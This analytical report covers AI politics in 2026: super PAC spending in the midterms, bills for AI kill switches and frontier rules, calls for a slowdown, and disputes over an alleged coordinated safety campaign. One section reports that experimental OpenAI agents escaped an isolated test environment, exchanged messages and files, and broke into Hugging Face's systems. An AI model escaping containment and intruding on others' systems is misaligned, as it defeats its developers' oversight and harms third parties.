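The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's loss should not be read as a vote against it. Jewish World Review's *AI reshaping politics* reports that Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million from his former employer, Michael Bloomberg. Leading the Future did not claim credit for the result. An AI safety advocate told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that the group had not said "a word celebrating Bores's loss". Earlier in the race, each network had shown Transformer a poll suggesting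 that its own spending was working, but the two polls disagreed sharply.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, flipping more than 40 House seats. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The next table counts the results that Gage lists by name, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

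| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

A candidate's party predicted the result far better than which network supported the candidate. In Florida's 25th District, the industry network, Leading the Future, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety network, Public First, supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Public First's four Democratic winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, but he ran in San Francisco, where Democrats rarely lose.

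Guardrails Alliance, a group that gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions, campaigned against four Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, and all five lost. Gomez's defeat is harder to attribute to the Democratic wave than the Republicans' defeats, but one such race is not enough to show that opposing AI money wins elections.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise, so the votes are weak evidence of fear of extinction. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, blames the Republican defeat on the war with Iran and rising costs. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes it partly to Democrats' use of anxiety about AI. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that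 AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests, even though his publication, Transformer, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

### From the Hugging Face incident to "a hoax"

Some advocates were asking for a slowdown before that summer's crisis. In June, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", so that superintelligence would arrive over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

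On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) cites independent investigators who found that the agents numbered more than a thousand and had exchanged messages and files. The incident was far from a catastrophe, and people regained control, but officials could no longer describe AI systems evading their developer as purely hypothetical.

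Two bipartisan bills followed on 23 July. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require a means of shutting AI systems down. Lieu, who in 2024 had wanted to know exactly what threat an AI law would stop, now said the danger was "no longer theoretical". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act, which he worked on with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would set national rules for frontier AI and override some state laws.

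Five days later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Some signatories went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the obstacles were that investors had tied roughly 40% of the stock market to expectations about AI and that officials feared a pause by American companies alone would give China the lead.

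Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. His public letter said that AI's developers sincerely believed the technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Duncan, 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). Within days, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI development was moving at an unsafe pace (Foster, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace it.

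Trump rejected the idea at once. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax." A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House repeated it. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

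The administration made the practical argument that a slowdown would let China catch up. This is a serious objection to an American pause, but a weaker one to a verified agreement that includes China. The attack on effective altruism did not address the risk. The agents had broken into Hugging Face regardless of whether the movement was right about bednets or population ethics, and neither Altman nor Musk took instructions from it.

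Trump's tone softened in the autumn, though he did not commit to any particular law. In early November, Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

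Other Republicans worried about the politics. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, urged the party to pass AI safety legislation before the 2028 election. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, said voters had already backed guardrails. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. The bill would still need Trump's signature. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the Democrats to divide over what to pass.

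### The claim of a coordinated campaign

Critics saw the summer's events as a plan. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case in late October. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to exploit the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. The argument rests on ties such as these:

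- Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.
- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. He was later a director of Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund.
- Steven Adler, who founded Guidelight, donated to Public First's Democratic super PAC, which Anthropic also finances indirectly.
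- Encode AI lists among its supporters a fund financed by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.
- Anthropic ranks first among the sources of Obernolte's campaign donations and second among Lieu's.

Most of these ties are public record, but several are weaker evidence than they seem. The FTX Future Fund closed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. Companies cannot legally give directly to candidates for Congress, so donations listed under Anthropic's name come from its employees or its political committee. Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, and their time there could have given them their own reasons to worry about AI companies.

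A shared funder or an old conference talk cannot show central direction. That would take stronger evidence, such as a message in which a donor told the organisers what to demand. Wang also describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, but it was a request for the means to do so if necessary. People who opposed a slowdown in 2026 could still support this milder request.

The word "premeditated" is partly right, because advocates had proposals ready and used a frightening event to promote them, as any lobby would. But OpenAI's own agents caused the event, and OpenAI helped disclose it.

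Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, made a broader charge in an essay for The Free Press. Kanchwala, in *'Attempted Coup': Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Slams Dangerous Ideology*, reports that he blamed effective altruism for needless panic. On CBS in October, Sankar said that many people in Silicon Valley had filled a "god-shaped hole" with "the machine God of AGI", and spoke of "mass psychosis" (Gruber, 2026, *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*). The claim of delusion is hard to reconcile with the idea of a calculated campaign, because deluded people can still organise but believe what they say. Sankar would have to explain why that belief is false.

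The same kinds of connections can be traced among the accusers. Peter Thiel co-founded both the Stanford Review and Palantir. Sacks and Joe Lonsdale both once edited the Review, and Lonsdale also co-founded Palantir and backs Leading the Future. Irwin and colleagues report that executives of Sacks's investment firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that opposes strict AI rules. These connections do not show that anyone told the Review what to print.

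*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) turned the accusation back on the accusers. Johnston used AI tools to collect over 10,000 Twitter posts and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen's investment firm or industry-funded political groups.

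Johnston's evidence has the same weakness as Wang's. Critics who read the same news may post about it in the same week without coordinating, and a search for accounts that attack AI safety cannot show what share of all the criticism came from those accounts. Johnston acknowledges that some of the loudest critics had no known ties to industry, and that well-funded groups do promote warnings about AI. Duncan, a software engineer, makes a criticism that does not depend on a conspiracy: the rationalist community has a history of abusive experiments and salvation stories, which he argues the public should know about before trusting its alumni on AI.

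The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, raises a better question about money in journalism. Its *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* says that the Tarbell Center, which funds reporting on AI, pays an average of more than $7,600 per article it supports. Readers should know when a grant paid for a story, but the payments do not show that the centre chose the reporters' conclusions. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the newsletter also calls Humans First, a campaign that the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon supported, a front for effective altruists. But Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders were already united by their distrust of AI companies, as Janssen (2026) describes in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. Both men had their own followings long before any effective altruist sought their help.

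Olvera replies that people in the movement who put the chance of human extinction above 50% are a loud minority. MacAskill was disappointed by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known book making their case. The movement is hard to direct from the centre when its founders criticise its most famous warnings. Olvera also suspects that some of the minority privately believe the risk is smaller and "convey certainty to spur action". If so, critics have reason to complain about honesty, though they have not proved coordination.

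### Did the attacks change public opinion?

Forlini suggests that the attacks may have backfired. A Politico poll published in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In May 2023, long before the attacks, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. The questions differ too much for the two-point difference to show a change in opinion.

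Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Coxon's resignation, the company leaders' call and Trump's "hoax" remarks all came within about a week, so any of them could explain the rise. To measure the attacks' effect, a researcher would have to show the Pentagon's slogan to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves' answers, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines about extinction.

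By December, after nearly three months of official hostility, Transformer was reporting on a poll with the headline that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. The attacks had evidently not turned voters against the idea, though it might have been even more popular without them, particularly among Republicans who trust Trump.
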